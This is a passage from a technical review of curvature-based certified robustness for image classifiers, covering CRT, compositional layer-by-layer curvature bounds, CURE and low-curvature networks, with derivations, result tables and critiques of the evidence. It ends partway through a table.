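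Small reductions in the weights greatly reduce K in deep networks. With four layers, the last term of the sum is a product that includes three squared weight norms and one entry of w, so shrinking every weight by a fifth reduces that term by 79%. Scaling down the class scores would also shrink K, but it would not enlarge the radius. Cross-entropy discourages this because it rises when the margins of correctly classified images fall.

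Curvature-based Robust Training, or CRT, combines the penalty with adversarial training. At each step, an attack searches for the perturbation within a chosen radius that lowers the margin most, and the network trains on the perturbed image instead of the original. Like the certificate, the attack uses the curvature bound to make its search convex. Adversarial training alone is not enough to control K. Networks that Singla and Feizi trained against projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes repeated small gradient steps, still had high curvature bounds when γ was zero.

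With γ = 0.01, the ranking of the two certificates reverses at three and four layers:

| Layers | Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.5, curvature | Mean curvature radius | Mean CROWN radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | penalty only | 98.08% | 83.53% | 0.847 | 0.325 |
| 3 | penalty only | 97.71% | 88.33% | 1.078 | 0.398 |
| 4 | penalty only | 97.41% | 89.61% | 1.053 | 0.406 |
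| 2 | CRT | 98.57% | 95.59% | 1.547 | 0.431 |
| 3 | CRT | 97.23% | 94.99% | 1.241 | 0.396 |
| 4 | CRT | 97.83% | 93.41% | 1.062 | 0.403 |

The penalty alone multiplied the mean curvature radius of the four-layer network by about 230 and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point. CROWN's radius on the same network doubled. Because CROWN doesn't use K, this suggests that the network really became more robust, or at least easier to certify by other means. The rest of the 230-fold increase probably comes mostly from a tighter bound.

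As with the penalised CIFAR-10 network of Entesari and colleagues, the training favours the curvature certificate. The table shows that a curvature certificate can beat CROWN on a network trained to suit it, but doesn't show that it is better for networks in general.

Adversarial training contributes less to the mean radius as depth increases. Adding it to the penalty raised the mean radius by 83% with two layers, 15% with three and 1% with four. Certified accuracy at 0.5 still rose by almost four points on the four-layer network, so adversarial training probably helped mainly the images whose radius had been just under 0.5.

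### Results against other certified training methods

A fairer comparison trains separate networks with each method. Singla and Feizi chose two other methods for this comparison, COAP (convex outer adversarial polytope) and CROWN-IBP. COAP finds a convex region containing every output that a perturbation could cause, and trains the network on the worst point in that region. CROWN-IBP trains with a mixture of CROWN's linear bounds and interval bounds, which carry a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the network. Singla and Feizi tried several settings of one CROWN-IBP parameter and kept the model with the best certified accuracy.

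The table gives certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.58 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of small clothing images in the same format. The CRT networks used softplus activations, with γ = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.07 for two, three and four layers.

| Data | Layers | CRT | CROWN-IBP, softplus | CROWN-IBP, ReLU | COAP, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 69.79% | 42.36% | 44.96% | 44.29% |
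| MNIST | 3 | 57.78% | 42.14% | 44.74% | 44.21% |
| MNIST | 4 | 53.19% | 41.34% | 43.83% | 44.66% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 54.39% | 47.19% | 48.61% | 46.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 53.4% | 46.52% | 48.69% | 46.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 49.6% | 46.21% | 48.08% | 45.1% |

CRT has the highest figure in every row, and its networks also classify unperturbed images better. On MNIST, their standard accuracy is between 95.6% and 98.7%, compared with 82.7% to 90.2% for the other methods. Singla and Feizi report the same ranking on both datasets at the smaller radius of 0.5.

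But CRT's lead over the best rival shrinks quickly with depth. On MNIST it is 25 points with two layers, 13 with three and 9 with four. On Fashion-MNIST it falls from 6 points to 5 and then to 1.5. The rivals' certified accuracy hardly changes with depth, so the lead shrinks almost entirely because CRT's falls. Each added layer needed a stronger penalty and produced a worse result, even though a deeper network should be able to represent anything a shallower one can. On MNIST, the standard accuracy of the CRT networks also fell, from 98.68% with two layers to 95.60% with four. The penalty probably caused most of this drop. In a separate test with four-layer sigmoid networks and no adversarial training, raising γ from 0 to 0.07 reduced accuracy from 98.22% to 95.24%.

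Singla and Feizi also compared CRT with randomized smoothing, and they claim higher certified accuracy for CRT only on networks with two or three layers. They caution that the comparison is indirect, because a smoothing certificate holds with high probability while theirs is deterministic.

The paper reports that the penalty and CRT again improved the certificates on CIFAR-10, but only in the appendix. It leaves CIFAR-10 out of the comparison with COAP and CROWN-IBP because shallow fully connected networks are known to do poorly on it. The claim to beat other certified training methods is therefore based on two sets of small greyscale images.

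### How well the evidence holds up

The mean radii come from 150 randomly chosen images that the network classified correctly. Two tables list different mean radii, 0.485 and 0.501, for identically described two-layer sigmoid networks with ordinary training, a difference of about 3%. Sampling error of that size could not produce the collapse or the reversal, but it could account for the 1% gain from adversarial training at four layers. The certified accuracies must come from a larger sample, because percentages of 150 images can only change in steps of about 0.67 points. Figures such as 69.79% are consistent with the full test set of 10,000.

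A more serious weakness is that, unless they state otherwise, Singla and Feizi compute the certificate only against the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score. Another rival may have a smaller curvature radius, so the published certified accuracies are upper limits on what the method would certify against all nine rival classes. The preprint's appendix gives results for other rivals, but per-class average radii do not show how often another rival has a smaller radius than the runner-up on the same image.

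Singla and Feizi's definition of certified accuracy is also ambiguous. "The fraction of correctly classified test samples" with a large enough certificate could mean a share of all test images or only of the correctly classified ones. The difference is small on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, the two-layer CRT network classifies 80.31% of images correctly, so its certified accuracy of 54.39% would be about 44% of all images under the second reading. The competing methods' figures would also fall if the same definition applied to them.

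COAP and CROWN-IBP were also at a disadvantage because they were designed mainly for l-infinity perturbations. Interval bounds suit that norm because the set of allowed images is a box. For an l2 ball, the box of neuron values after the first layer has corners far outside what any perturbation can reach, and the later bounds have to allow for them. An l2 radius of 1.58 on MNIST guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.056, so CRT's lead in l2 is no reason to expect one in l-infinity.

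The preprint misprints the CRT results for the three-layer network. It gives the same radii, 0.398 for CROWN and 1.078 for curvature, for training with the penalty alone and for CRT, which would mean that adversarial training added nothing at three layers. The version that Singla and Feizi published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2020 corrects the CRT radii to 0.396 and 1.241, which match the preprint's own appendix. The curvature radius is larger than CROWN's in both pairs, so the reversal still holds.

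All the main comparisons use fully connected networks with at most four layers. In the published version, Singla and Feizi note that the Hessian formula also holds for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, and that computing the bound would then require the operator norm of each convolution. The only convolutional results they cite are preliminary, from 2019, for a network with a single convolutional layer. They left larger networks and tighter bounds to future work, and Entesari and colleagues published a tighter layer-by-layer bound in 2024.

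## Layer-by-layer curvature bounds for deeper and convolutional networks

The 2020 bound of Singla and Feizi covers one score at a time and assumes plain fully connected layers. It certified almost nothing on a four-layer network trained in the ordinary way. Entesari and colleagues replaced it with a rule that computes a curvature constant for the composition of two functions from the Lipschitz and curvature constants of each. Applying the rule once per layer gives a curvature constant for the whole network, including networks with convolutions or skip connections. The deepest network they certify has eight layers. Like the 2020 certificates, theirs depend on training that keeps the curvature low.

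### The composition rule

Let h(x) = f(g(x)), and write D for the Jacobian. By the chain rule,

Dh(x) = Df(g(x)) Dg(x)

To bound how much Dh changes between two inputs x and x′, subtract the two Jacobians, then add and subtract the mixed product Df(g(x)) Dg(x′):

Dh(x) − Dh(x′) = Df(g(x)) [Dg(x) − Dg(x′)] + [Df(g(x)) − Df(g(x′))] Dg(x′)

In the first term, Df has norm at most L_f, and Dg changes by at most K_g‖x − x′‖. In the second, g(x) and g(x′) lie at most L_g‖x − x′‖ apart, so Df changes by at most K_f L_g‖x − x′‖, and Dg(x′) multiplies this by at most L_g. Together they give

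K_h ≤ L_f K_g + K_f L_g²

The outer function f can amplify the curvature of the inner function g by a factor of L_f. The curvature of f is multiplied by L_g twice, because g stretches both the distance between the two inputs and the direction in which the slope is measured. For tanh(tanh(x)), where both functions have L = 1 and K = 0.77, the rule gives 1.54, the same as the 2020 bound.

The derivation doesn't use second derivatives, so it covers ELU and functions with several outputs. It also works in other norms, where L_g² becomes the product of two Lipschitz constants of g, one for the perturbation's norm and one for its dual norm. All the experiments use the l2 norm.

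For a network of N layers, let a_k be the Lipschitz constant of layer k alone, A_k that of the first k layers together, and c_k the Lipschitz constant of layer k's own Jacobian. Taking g as the first k − 1 layers and f as layer k turns the rule into a recursion for K_k, the curvature constant of the first k layers:

K_k = a_k K_{k−1} + c_k A_{k−1}², with K₀ = 0 and A₀ = 1

K_N bounds the change in the Jacobian of all the class scores. In l2, the margin between two classes has a curvature constant of at most √2 K_N.

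### The three constants

Entesari and colleagues write a layer as

x → Hx + Gσ(Wx)

where σ is the activation and H, G and W are matrices. A plain layer has H = 0 and G equal to the identity. In a residual layer, Hx is the skip connection, which carries the input past the activation. Biases shift the activation's input but change none of the constants.

The simplest bound on a_k adds the norms of the two parts, ‖H‖ + ‖G‖‖W‖, if the activation's slope is at most 1. This ignores the fact that the slope of an activation such as tanh is never negative. A loop transformation, a device from control theory, uses that fact by splitting off the line halfway between the smallest and largest slopes. For tanh, whose slope lies between 0 and 1,

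tanh(z) = z/2 + ψ(z)

The slope of the remainder ψ lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The layer then has the Lipschitz bound

‖H + ½GW‖ + ½‖G‖‖W‖

For the one-dimensional layer x − tanh(x), the simple bound on the Lipschitz constant is 2, while the transformed bound is 1, the exact value. For a plain layer, the two bounds are equal because both formulas reduce to ‖W‖.

Plain layers do gain when several are combined. LipLT, the method introduced in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), applies the transformation to every layer and multiplies out the linear parts before taking norms. For two plain tanh layers it gives

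A₂ = ¼‖W₂W₁‖ + ¾‖W₂‖‖W₁‖

In the earlier example of two matrices that each stretch a different direction tenfold, the product of norms is 100 and this bound is 77.5. This bound is still far above ‖W₂W₁‖ = 10, but the recursion squares A, so the curvature term that uses A is 40% smaller than with the product of norms.

The remaining constant, c_k, bounds the change in the layer's Jacobian, H + G diag(σ′(Wx)) W. The skip connection contributes nothing because H is constant. Moving x by a distance r changes the input of neuron i by at most r times the length of row i of W. With h as the largest rate at which the activation's slope can change, this gives

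c_k = h ‖G‖ ‖W‖ × (length of the longest row of W)

For plain layers in l2, a tighter version is c_k = h‖TW‖, where T is a diagonal matrix of the row lengths. It weights each row by its own length instead of the length of the longest row. Suppose W has 100 identical rows of length 1 and one row of length 5 at right angles to them. The norm of W is 10, so the first formula gives 50h, while the second gives 25h. Entesari and colleagues prove this version by flattening the Jacobian into a vector and treating it as the output of another network layer. This lets any method for bounding Lipschitz constants also bound c_k.

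### Convolutions and cost

A convolution is a linear map, so it has a weight matrix like any other layer, but the matrix is very large. The first layer of one of the CIFAR-10 networks applies 32 filters to a 32 × 32 colour image. Its full matrix has about 100 million entries, although the filters contain only 864 weights. According to Entesari and colleagues, the 2020 method would in principle work on such matrices but would take a prohibitive amount of computation. Their own bound needs only the operator norm and the longest row. Power iteration finds the norm by repeatedly applying the convolution and its transpose, and the longest row can be read off the filters because the rows repeat the filters' weights.

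The table gives the order of the number of multiplications for layers of width n, counting one step of power iteration per norm. A certificate requires converged norms, which take several times as many multiplications.

| Quantity | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of one layer | n² |
| Jacobian constant from norms and the longest row | n² |
| Jacobian constant from the flattened Jacobian of a residual layer | n³ |
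| Lipschitz constant of the first k layers, by LipLT | k²n² |

In a residual layer of width n, the flattened Jacobian takes about n³ multiplications, compared with about n² for a forward pass through the layer. At a width of 1,024, that is about a billion compared with a million. Entesari and colleagues name the flattened Jacobian and LipLT as the main bottlenecks. Plain layers avoid the n³ computation because ‖TW‖ takes only n² multiplications. LipLT has to run for every k, so its total computation grows with the cube of the depth, though a GPU implementation shortens the running time considerably. The recursion takes a few multiplications per layer.

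These computations are done once per network. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a_k and A_k are at most 1 by construction, so only c_k needs computing. Certifying an image then requires its nine margin gradients in addition to the single forward pass that Brau and colleagues count for a Lipschitz certificate.

### How the bound grows with depth

If all N layers have the same Lipschitz constant a and the same Jacobian constant c, and A_k is the plain product aᵏ, the recursion adds up to

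K_N = c a^(N−1) (1 + a + … + a^(N−1))

With a = 2 and six layers, the curvature bound is 32 × 63 × c = 2,016c, while the Lipschitz constant is 64. With a = 1, the curvature bound is 6c.

This illustration treats a and c as independent, but in a real layer larger weights raise both. If each weight matrix is a multiplied by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths, then a tanh layer has c = 0.77a². The next table uses this value for six layers, with an invented margin of 0.4 and a gradient of zero at the input, which is the most favourable case for the curvature certificate.

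| a | Lipschitz bound | Curvature bound | Lipschitz radius | Curvature radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 11.4 | 273 | 0.035 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 64 | 6,208 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

The curvature bound K grows roughly as the square of the Lipschitz bound. But the curvature radius at zero gradient is inversely proportional to the square root of K, so the two radii shrink at similar rates. In this example, large weights make both certificates useless but don't change which one gives the larger radius.

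Keeping a at 1 prevents the explosion, and K then grows by c with every layer. The Lipschitz bound stays at 1 at any depth, so depth now favours the Lipschitz certificate. In another invented example, a network has 20 orthogonal tanh layers and a margin with L = 1, which gives a curvature bound of 20 × 0.77 = 15.4. To certify a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, the Lipschitz certificate needs a margin of 0.141, while the curvature certificate needs at least Kr²/2 = 0.153, even where the gradient is zero. At this radius, the global curvature bound therefore cannot certify any image that the Lipschitz certificate misses, and the same is true for any such network with 19 or more layers.

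The curvature bound can still help if both limits on the slope are used together, as in the combined radius derived earlier. At zero gradient, a margin of 0.109 is then enough to certify a radius of 36/255. The curvature constant of 15.4 may also be much larger than necessary. For a chain of 20 single tanh neurons with weights of 1, the true constant is roughly 3, and with that value the curvature bound would be the higher of the two up to a distance of more than 0.6.

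*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* derives the same linear growth from the Hessian. For a network with spectrally normalised or orthogonal layers and an overall Lipschitz bound γ, each hidden layer adds γ^(3/2) times h to the curvature bound. The exponent agrees with the composition rule, because the construction scales both the input and the output by √γ, and the rule counts the input scale twice and the output scale once. On randomly initialised tanh networks with two to five layers of 16 neurons, the curvature bound grew much faster for ordinary networks than for Lipschitz-constrained ones. The comparison used a different formula for each type of network, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

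### Anchored constants

The certificate for a single image needs only anchored constants, and the composition rule has an anchored version:

K_h(x) ≤ L_f K_g(x) + ‖Dg(x)‖ K_f(g(x)) L_g(x)

A constant followed by a point in brackets is anchored at that point. The norm of the Jacobian at x replaces one of the two factors of L_g. Only L_f remains global, because the perturbation may move the input of f to a point where f is steep.

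For tanh, the anchored Lipschitz constant at a point is the slope of the line through that point that is tangent to the curve elsewhere. Entesari and colleagues solve for this tangent numerically on a grid of points before certification, then look up the values. For the certificate to be rigorous, values between grid points must be rounded up. The layer's anchored constant is then computed as ‖diag(s)W‖, where s lists the anchored constants of its neurons.

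How much this helps depends on the weights. If W is orthogonal, ‖diag(s)W‖ equals the largest entry of s, so a single neuron with an input near zero keeps the constant close to 1. The exact Jacobian can be much smaller, because the steep neurons of one layer need not line up with those of the next. If the Jacobian of the first k layers in the 20-layer example has norm 0.9ᵏ at some image, and every other constant keeps its worst-case value, the bound on the curvature falls from 15.4 to 6.8. The gradient of the output at that image is then at most 0.12, and the curvature-based lower bound on the output is higher than the Lipschitz one up to a distance of at least 0.26, compared with 36/255 ≈ 0.14.

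On fully connected MNIST networks of several depths, Entesari and colleagues found that anchoring considerably lowered both the average Lipschitz bound and the average curvature bound across the test images. Anchoring therefore improves both certificates, but the results don't show which improves more. Anchored bounds must be calculated separately for each image, while the global constants apply to the whole network.

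### Comparison with the 2020 bound

Entesari and colleagues compared the two curvature bounds directly on a six-layer fully connected network, trained on MNIST with a curvature penalty. They computed K both ways and used the 2020 optimisation method to find the radii in each case, so any difference came from K alone. The new bound gave larger radii. They graph the radii and the improvement for each image but don't report an average. If the penalty used the new bound, as it did in their other experiments, the training also favoured that bound.

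The new bound improves on the 2020 one mainly in how it handles the effect of later layers. The 2020 bound uses absolute values, which rule out any cancellation, whereas the new one uses operator norms, which allow for cancellation within each matrix. For a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix scaled to have norm 1, the new recursion multiplies the curvature of earlier layers by 1. The 2020 recursion multiplies it by about 13, the sum of the absolute values in a typical column, and does so again at every such layer.

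The new bound need not be the smaller one on a shallow network. With a single hidden layer, the 2020 bound depends on the largest output weight, while composing the hidden layer with the output layer uses the length of the whole vector of output weights. If 1,024 output weights are equal, that length is 32 times the largest weight. Entesari and Fazlyab avoid this loss by treating the last hidden layer and the output weights w as one block, with the curvature bound

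h ‖Wᵀ diag(w)‖ ‖W‖

This never exceeds h‖W‖² max |w_j|, which is the general 2020 formula for two layers.

### Training with a curvature penalty

The recursion consists of differentiable operations, so a training loss can include its result. Entesari and colleagues consider rewarding a large certified radius for each correctly classified image, which is possible because the radius has a closed form, but this can take a lot of computation on a large training set. They instead add λK to the loss, with one value of K for the whole network, which takes less computation.

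On a 1-Lipschitz network, the penalised bound is the sum of the layers' constants, c₁ + … + c_N. The choice of activation fixes h, so only changing the weights can lower the bound. In a residual layer, smaller values of G or W bring the layer closer to a linear map, which has no curvature. However, a more nearly linear network can represent fewer functions.

Training adjusts λ after every batch. On CIFAR-10, λ rises while average training accuracy is above 60% and falls while accuracy is below 60%, down to a floor of 0.01. (The printed update takes a minimum where this description requires a maximum.) The rule gives up accuracy above 60% in exchange for lower curvature, which helps explain why the penalised networks end up near 60%.

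### Results on CIFAR-10

The experiments use three architectures. 6C2F has six convolutional and two fully connected layers, and 6F has six fully connected layers. Lip-3C1F is a 1-Lipschitz network with three residual convolutional layers and one residual fully connected layer. It uses SLL (SDP-based Lipschitz) layers from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), which derives them from a matrix condition that guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1.

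CRM, the competing method on the first two architectures, comes from the 2023 work that introduced LipLT. It trains networks to have large Lipschitz radii, using a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes. CCRC (Compositional Curvature-based Robustness Certificate) is the new method. All figures are percentages. The three l2 radii are about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424, for images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

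| Network | Parameters | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6C2F | 0.7 million | standard | 79.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6C2F | 0.7 million | CRM | 58.57 | 36.25 | 18.36 | 7.37 |
| 6C2F | 0.7 million | CCRC | 61.15 | 49.53 | 33.36 | 16.95 |
| 6F | 4 million | standard | 61.89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6F | 4 million | CRM | 60.63 | 42.73 | 24.75 | 12.6 |
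| 6F | 4 million | CCRC | 62.1 | 52.09 | 40.8 | 29.17 |
| Lip-3C1F | 1 million | SLL | 57.2 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 26.5 |
| Lip-3C1F | 1 million | SLL + CCRC | 53.2 | 46.6 | 39.3 | 31.6 |

CCRC has higher certified accuracy than CRM at every radius on both architectures, and higher clean accuracy. At a radius of 36/255, its certified accuracy is 13 percentage points higher on 6C2F and 9 points higher on 6F. At 108/255, CCRC certifies 2.3 times as many images as CRM on each network.

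With standard training, the convolutional network 6C2F is 18 points more accurate on clean images than 6F, but with the penalty it is slightly less accurate and certifies fewer images at every radius. This may be because it has less than a fifth as many parameters, or because it has two more layers, each of which adds slack to the bound. The table doesn't show which explanation is right.

On the 1-Lipschitz network, the penalty lowered clean accuracy from 57.2% to 53.2% and raised certified accuracy by 1.6 points at the smallest radius and 5.1 points at the largest. Among correctly classified images, the share certified at radius 108/255 rose from 46% to 59%. A user who cares mainly about unperturbed images would still prefer the original network. This comparison is the most demanding in the table because the network's SLL layers already keep its Lipschitz constant small.

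CRM may have been at a disadvantage at the two larger radii, 72/255 and 108/255. In the CIFAR-10 settings published with *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, training stops rewarding increases in an image's certified radius once it exceeds 0.2, which is above 36/255 but below the other two radii. If Entesari and colleagues kept this setting, training did not directly push the CRM networks to reach the larger radii. The CIFAR-10 results are also averages over only two training runs, with no measure of their spread.

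### How much comes from the certificate

Each CCRC row changes both the training and the certificate, so the table does not show which of them produced the gain. Separating their effects would require certifying each network with both constants.

An appendix gives part of this comparison for the test described earlier, in which the curvature certificate was always at least as large as the other certificate on a curvature-penalised 6F network. The histogram of the differences runs from 0 to 1 and the histogram of the radii runs to 1.75, so some of the gains are probably large compared with the radii in the table. Entesari and colleagues do not convert these radii into certified accuracies.

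The opposite test would apply the curvature certificate to a network trained for a small Lipschitz constant, such as the CRM networks or the unpenalised SLL network. If it certified more images there, the gain would come from the certificate itself. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix reports this test or the Lipschitz certified accuracy of the penalised SLL network, which would take one forward pass per image to compute because the network is 1-Lipschitz. The penalised SLL network also wasn't trained for low curvature alone. As in the original SLL work, its loss subtracts √2 from the correct class's score, the most that the margin of a 1-Lipschitz network can fall over a distance of 1.

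Without the penalty, the certificate certifies no images at even the smallest radius, as the rows for standard training show. With the penalty, it can come close to the best possible result. On another 6F network, with a clean accuracy of 56.19%, it certified 47.16% of images at a radius of 36/255, while 48.46% withstood projected gradient descent (PGD). No certificate could prove more than 48.46% there, so a perfect one would add at most 1.3 points, and any further improvement would require a more robust network.

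### Attack certificates

The main test of attack certificates uses the same 6F network. The method produced a certificate for 808 test images, and for 645 of them the distance was at most 36/255. Those 645 images, 6.45% of the test set, are not robust at that radius. Subtracting them from the clean accuracy of 56.19% gives an upper bound of 49.74% on robust accuracy. Entesari and colleagues conclude that the network's true robust accuracy lies between 47.16% and 49.74%.

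The paper's PGD result gives a tighter upper limit. Every PGD success is an actual adversarial example, so the true robust accuracy cannot exceed 48.46%. This narrows the range from 2.58 points to 1.30 and leaves 130 images undecided instead of 258. PGD might have failed on some images that have an attack certificate. If so, combining the two results would lower the limit further, but the paper doesn't report the overlap.

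Attack certificates also overlap with ordinary attacks. In l2, the proof uses a single step straight against the margin's gradient. Anyone can test that step by running the network on the perturbed image, without knowing K. The certificate makes this test unnecessary, but it cannot prove a distance greater than g/K, where g is the length of the gradient. A loose bound therefore restricts it to images very close to the boundary. On a 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 network with about 50% accuracy, it covered only about 150 of some 5,000 correctly classified images, all with distances below 0.07.

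### Later work on the same recursion

Entesari and Fazlyab use the Lipschitz and curvature constants of each layer and subnetwork in another recursion, which bounds how fast the Hessian changes. Looseness in the 2024 constants therefore makes the newer bound looser too.

Better Lipschitz constants would tighten the curvature recursion without changing its form. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu, 2025) computes proven Lipschitz bounds for a limited region of inputs by working through the network in stages instead of solving one large optimisation problem. The bounds were much tighter than global ones, and on small enough regions they approached the norm of the exact Jacobian. The paper does not bound curvature, but it provides the kind of bounds that the recursion needs for A_k. A radius based on these local constants could not extend beyond the chosen region.

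## Deep networks trained for low curvature without a certificate

The deepest network that Entesari and colleagues certified has eight layers, and many image classifiers are much deeper. Researchers have trained networks with 18 or more layers for low curvature, but none of these networks has a proven curvature bound. In one case, they reduced the average Hessian norm at test images 39-fold and lost almost no accuracy. During training, they penalized estimates of curvature or separate properties of the layers, whereas the earlier methods penalized a proven bound.

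### Measured, maximum and proven curvature

The curvature of a network can mean three things. Measured curvature is the Hessian norm at particular inputs, usually test images. Maximum curvature is the largest Hessian norm in a region, such as a ball around an image or the whole input space. A proven bound is a number that a theorem guarantees is at least the maximum, and only a proven bound can support a certificate.

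For the chain of three tanh neurons in the four-layer example, the measured curvature at x = 2 is 0.039, the maximum over all inputs is 1.25, and the proven bound is 2.31. The measurement is 32 times smaller than the maximum, while the bound is less than twice the maximum. For deep classifiers the maximum is unknown, so a large gap between measurement and bound may mean that the measurement is far below the maximum or that the bound is far above it.

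Most of these measurements also concern the training loss instead of the margin. The loss is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It flattens as the network becomes confident, so its Hessian can be small even when the Hessian of the margin is not.

### Penalising an estimate of curvature

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues took a trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with skip connections, and trained it for a few more epochs on adversarial examples. The eigenvalues of the loss Hessian at 100 random test images became much smaller. To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it, they then penalised curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples. They call this method CURE.

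The Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has more than nine million entries. CURE avoids computing it by comparing two gradients a short step apart:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

Here ℓ is the loss, z is a direction and h is the length of the step. The formula becomes exact as h shrinks to zero, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues deliberately keep h finite. The Hessian of a ReLU network's scores is zero at almost every input, but a finite step that crosses from one linear piece into another captures the jump in the gradient.

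Averaging ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions would give the sum of the squared eigenvalues, but it would take many backward passes. Since only a few eigenvalues are large, and the gradient tends to point towards the most curved direction, CURE uses a single direction per image. This is the sign of each entry of the gradient, rescaled to unit length. The training loss is then

ℓ(x) + γ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

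The estimated sum of squared eigenvalues also fell during training, although the penalty covers only one direction.

### Bounds for a quadratic model

To explain why low curvature should help, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assume that the loss near an image equals its second-order Taylor polynomial. Let c be the amount by which the loss can rise before the answer changes, g the length of its gradient, and ν the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian at the image. The smallest perturbation that fools this quadratic model has a length of at least

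(−g + √(g² + 2νc)) / ν

This is the formula for the certified radius with c in place of the margin and ν in place of K. Replacing g with the component of the gradient along the most curved direction gives an upper limit instead. The two limits are equal when the gradient points in that direction. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for random vectors.

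These limits hold for the quadratic model but not for the network, because ν describes the curvature only at the image. At x = 2, the tanh curve has a second derivative of magnitude 0.136. Using this value in the formula gives a radius of 3.28, although the boundary is only 2 away. The proven constant of 0.770 gave a valid radius of 1.49. For a piecewise linear margin, the measured Hessian is zero, so the formula gives m/g, the radius for a margin with no bends.

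*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) proves a robustness theorem that, like that of Weng and colleagues, uses the Hessian norm throughout a ball around the input. A penalty evaluated at one or two points per image does not bound the Hessian norm throughout that ball. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues left provably robust networks to future work.

### CURE under attack

Two pre-trained networks, ResNet-18 and the deeper and wider WideResNet-28×10, were fine-tuned with CURE for 20 epochs. They were then attacked with 20 steps of PGD, which could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

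| Network | Test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18 | attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet | clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet | attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieves most of the robustness of adversarial training, which supports the claim that low curvature is a cause of robustness. Low curvature doesn't account for all of that robustness, particularly on ResNet-18, and CURE lowers clean accuracy by more than 11 points on both networks. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, CURE reached 28.4% accuracy under a slightly larger attack, compared with 33% for adversarial training.

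Penalties on the gradient can make a network look robust merely by giving attacks no useful direction to follow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for this. Increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients, left it at 44.5%. These results are good evidence that the robustness is real, though they don't prove it.

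### Low-curvature networks

CURE reduces curvature near the training images. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, instead designed layers that keep curvature low everywhere. They measure it relative to the gradient, because multiplying a function by ten makes its Hessian ten times larger without making the function any less linear. Their normalised curvature is

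C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

where f is the loss and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If C is 25, the gradient changes by up to about a quarter of its length over a distance of 0.01.

Their design follows from a theorem that splits the normalised curvature of a network into one term per layer:

C ≤ Σ n_i C_i L_1 L_2 … L_(i−1)

C_i is the largest normalised curvature of layer i, n_i is its width, and the L factors are the Lipschitz constants of the layers before it. Linear layers have no curvature, so a low-curvature network needs gently curved activations and linear layers with small Lipschitz constants.

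Each layer uses centred softplus, log((1 + e^(βx))/2)/β, as its activation, with its own trainable β. Like ordinary softplus, it resembles ReLU when β is large, but as β goes to 0 it approaches the straight line x/2. Ordinary softplus has no such limit because its value at zero, log(2)/β, grows without bound as β goes to 0, so the centred version subtracts that value.

Spectral normalisation divides each convolution or fully connected weight matrix by its operator norm, so the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Batch normalisation rescales each channel by its typical spread. After training, it multiplies each channel by a fixed factor, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest of these factors. Networks with this constant forced to 1 tended to diverge or fail to train, so Srinivas and colleagues cap it at a trainable value γ for each layer.

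The training penalty is a weighted sum of all the β values and the logarithms of all the γ values. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants, as in the theorem, would make the penalty grow exponentially with depth. The penalty also omits the widths, which matter in a certificate because they can be large. For example, a layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values has a width of 65,536. Srinivas and colleagues do not report the bound's value for any trained network.

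The theorem also fails for layers with more than one neuron. Consider a network with one input and two softplus neurons:

f(x) = log(1 + eˣ) − ½ log(1 + e^(2x))

At x = 0 its slope is zero and its second derivative is −1/4, so its normalised curvature is 1/(4ε), which far exceeds the theorem's limit of about 4.5 when ε is small. The proof fails because the effects of different neurons can cancel in the gradient without cancelling in the Hessian. The error doesn't affect the measurements, and the penalty still makes sense, because the composition rule of Entesari and colleagues also depends on the curvature of the activations and the Lipschitz constants of the layers.

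### Measured curvature, accuracy and cost

Srinivas and colleagues compared several methods of training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The first three numerical columns are averages over test images, and the attack is l2 PGD with a radius of 0.2. The standard network uses a very sharp softplus, which approximates ReLU but has a Hessian.

| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
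|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% | 16.1% | 100 |
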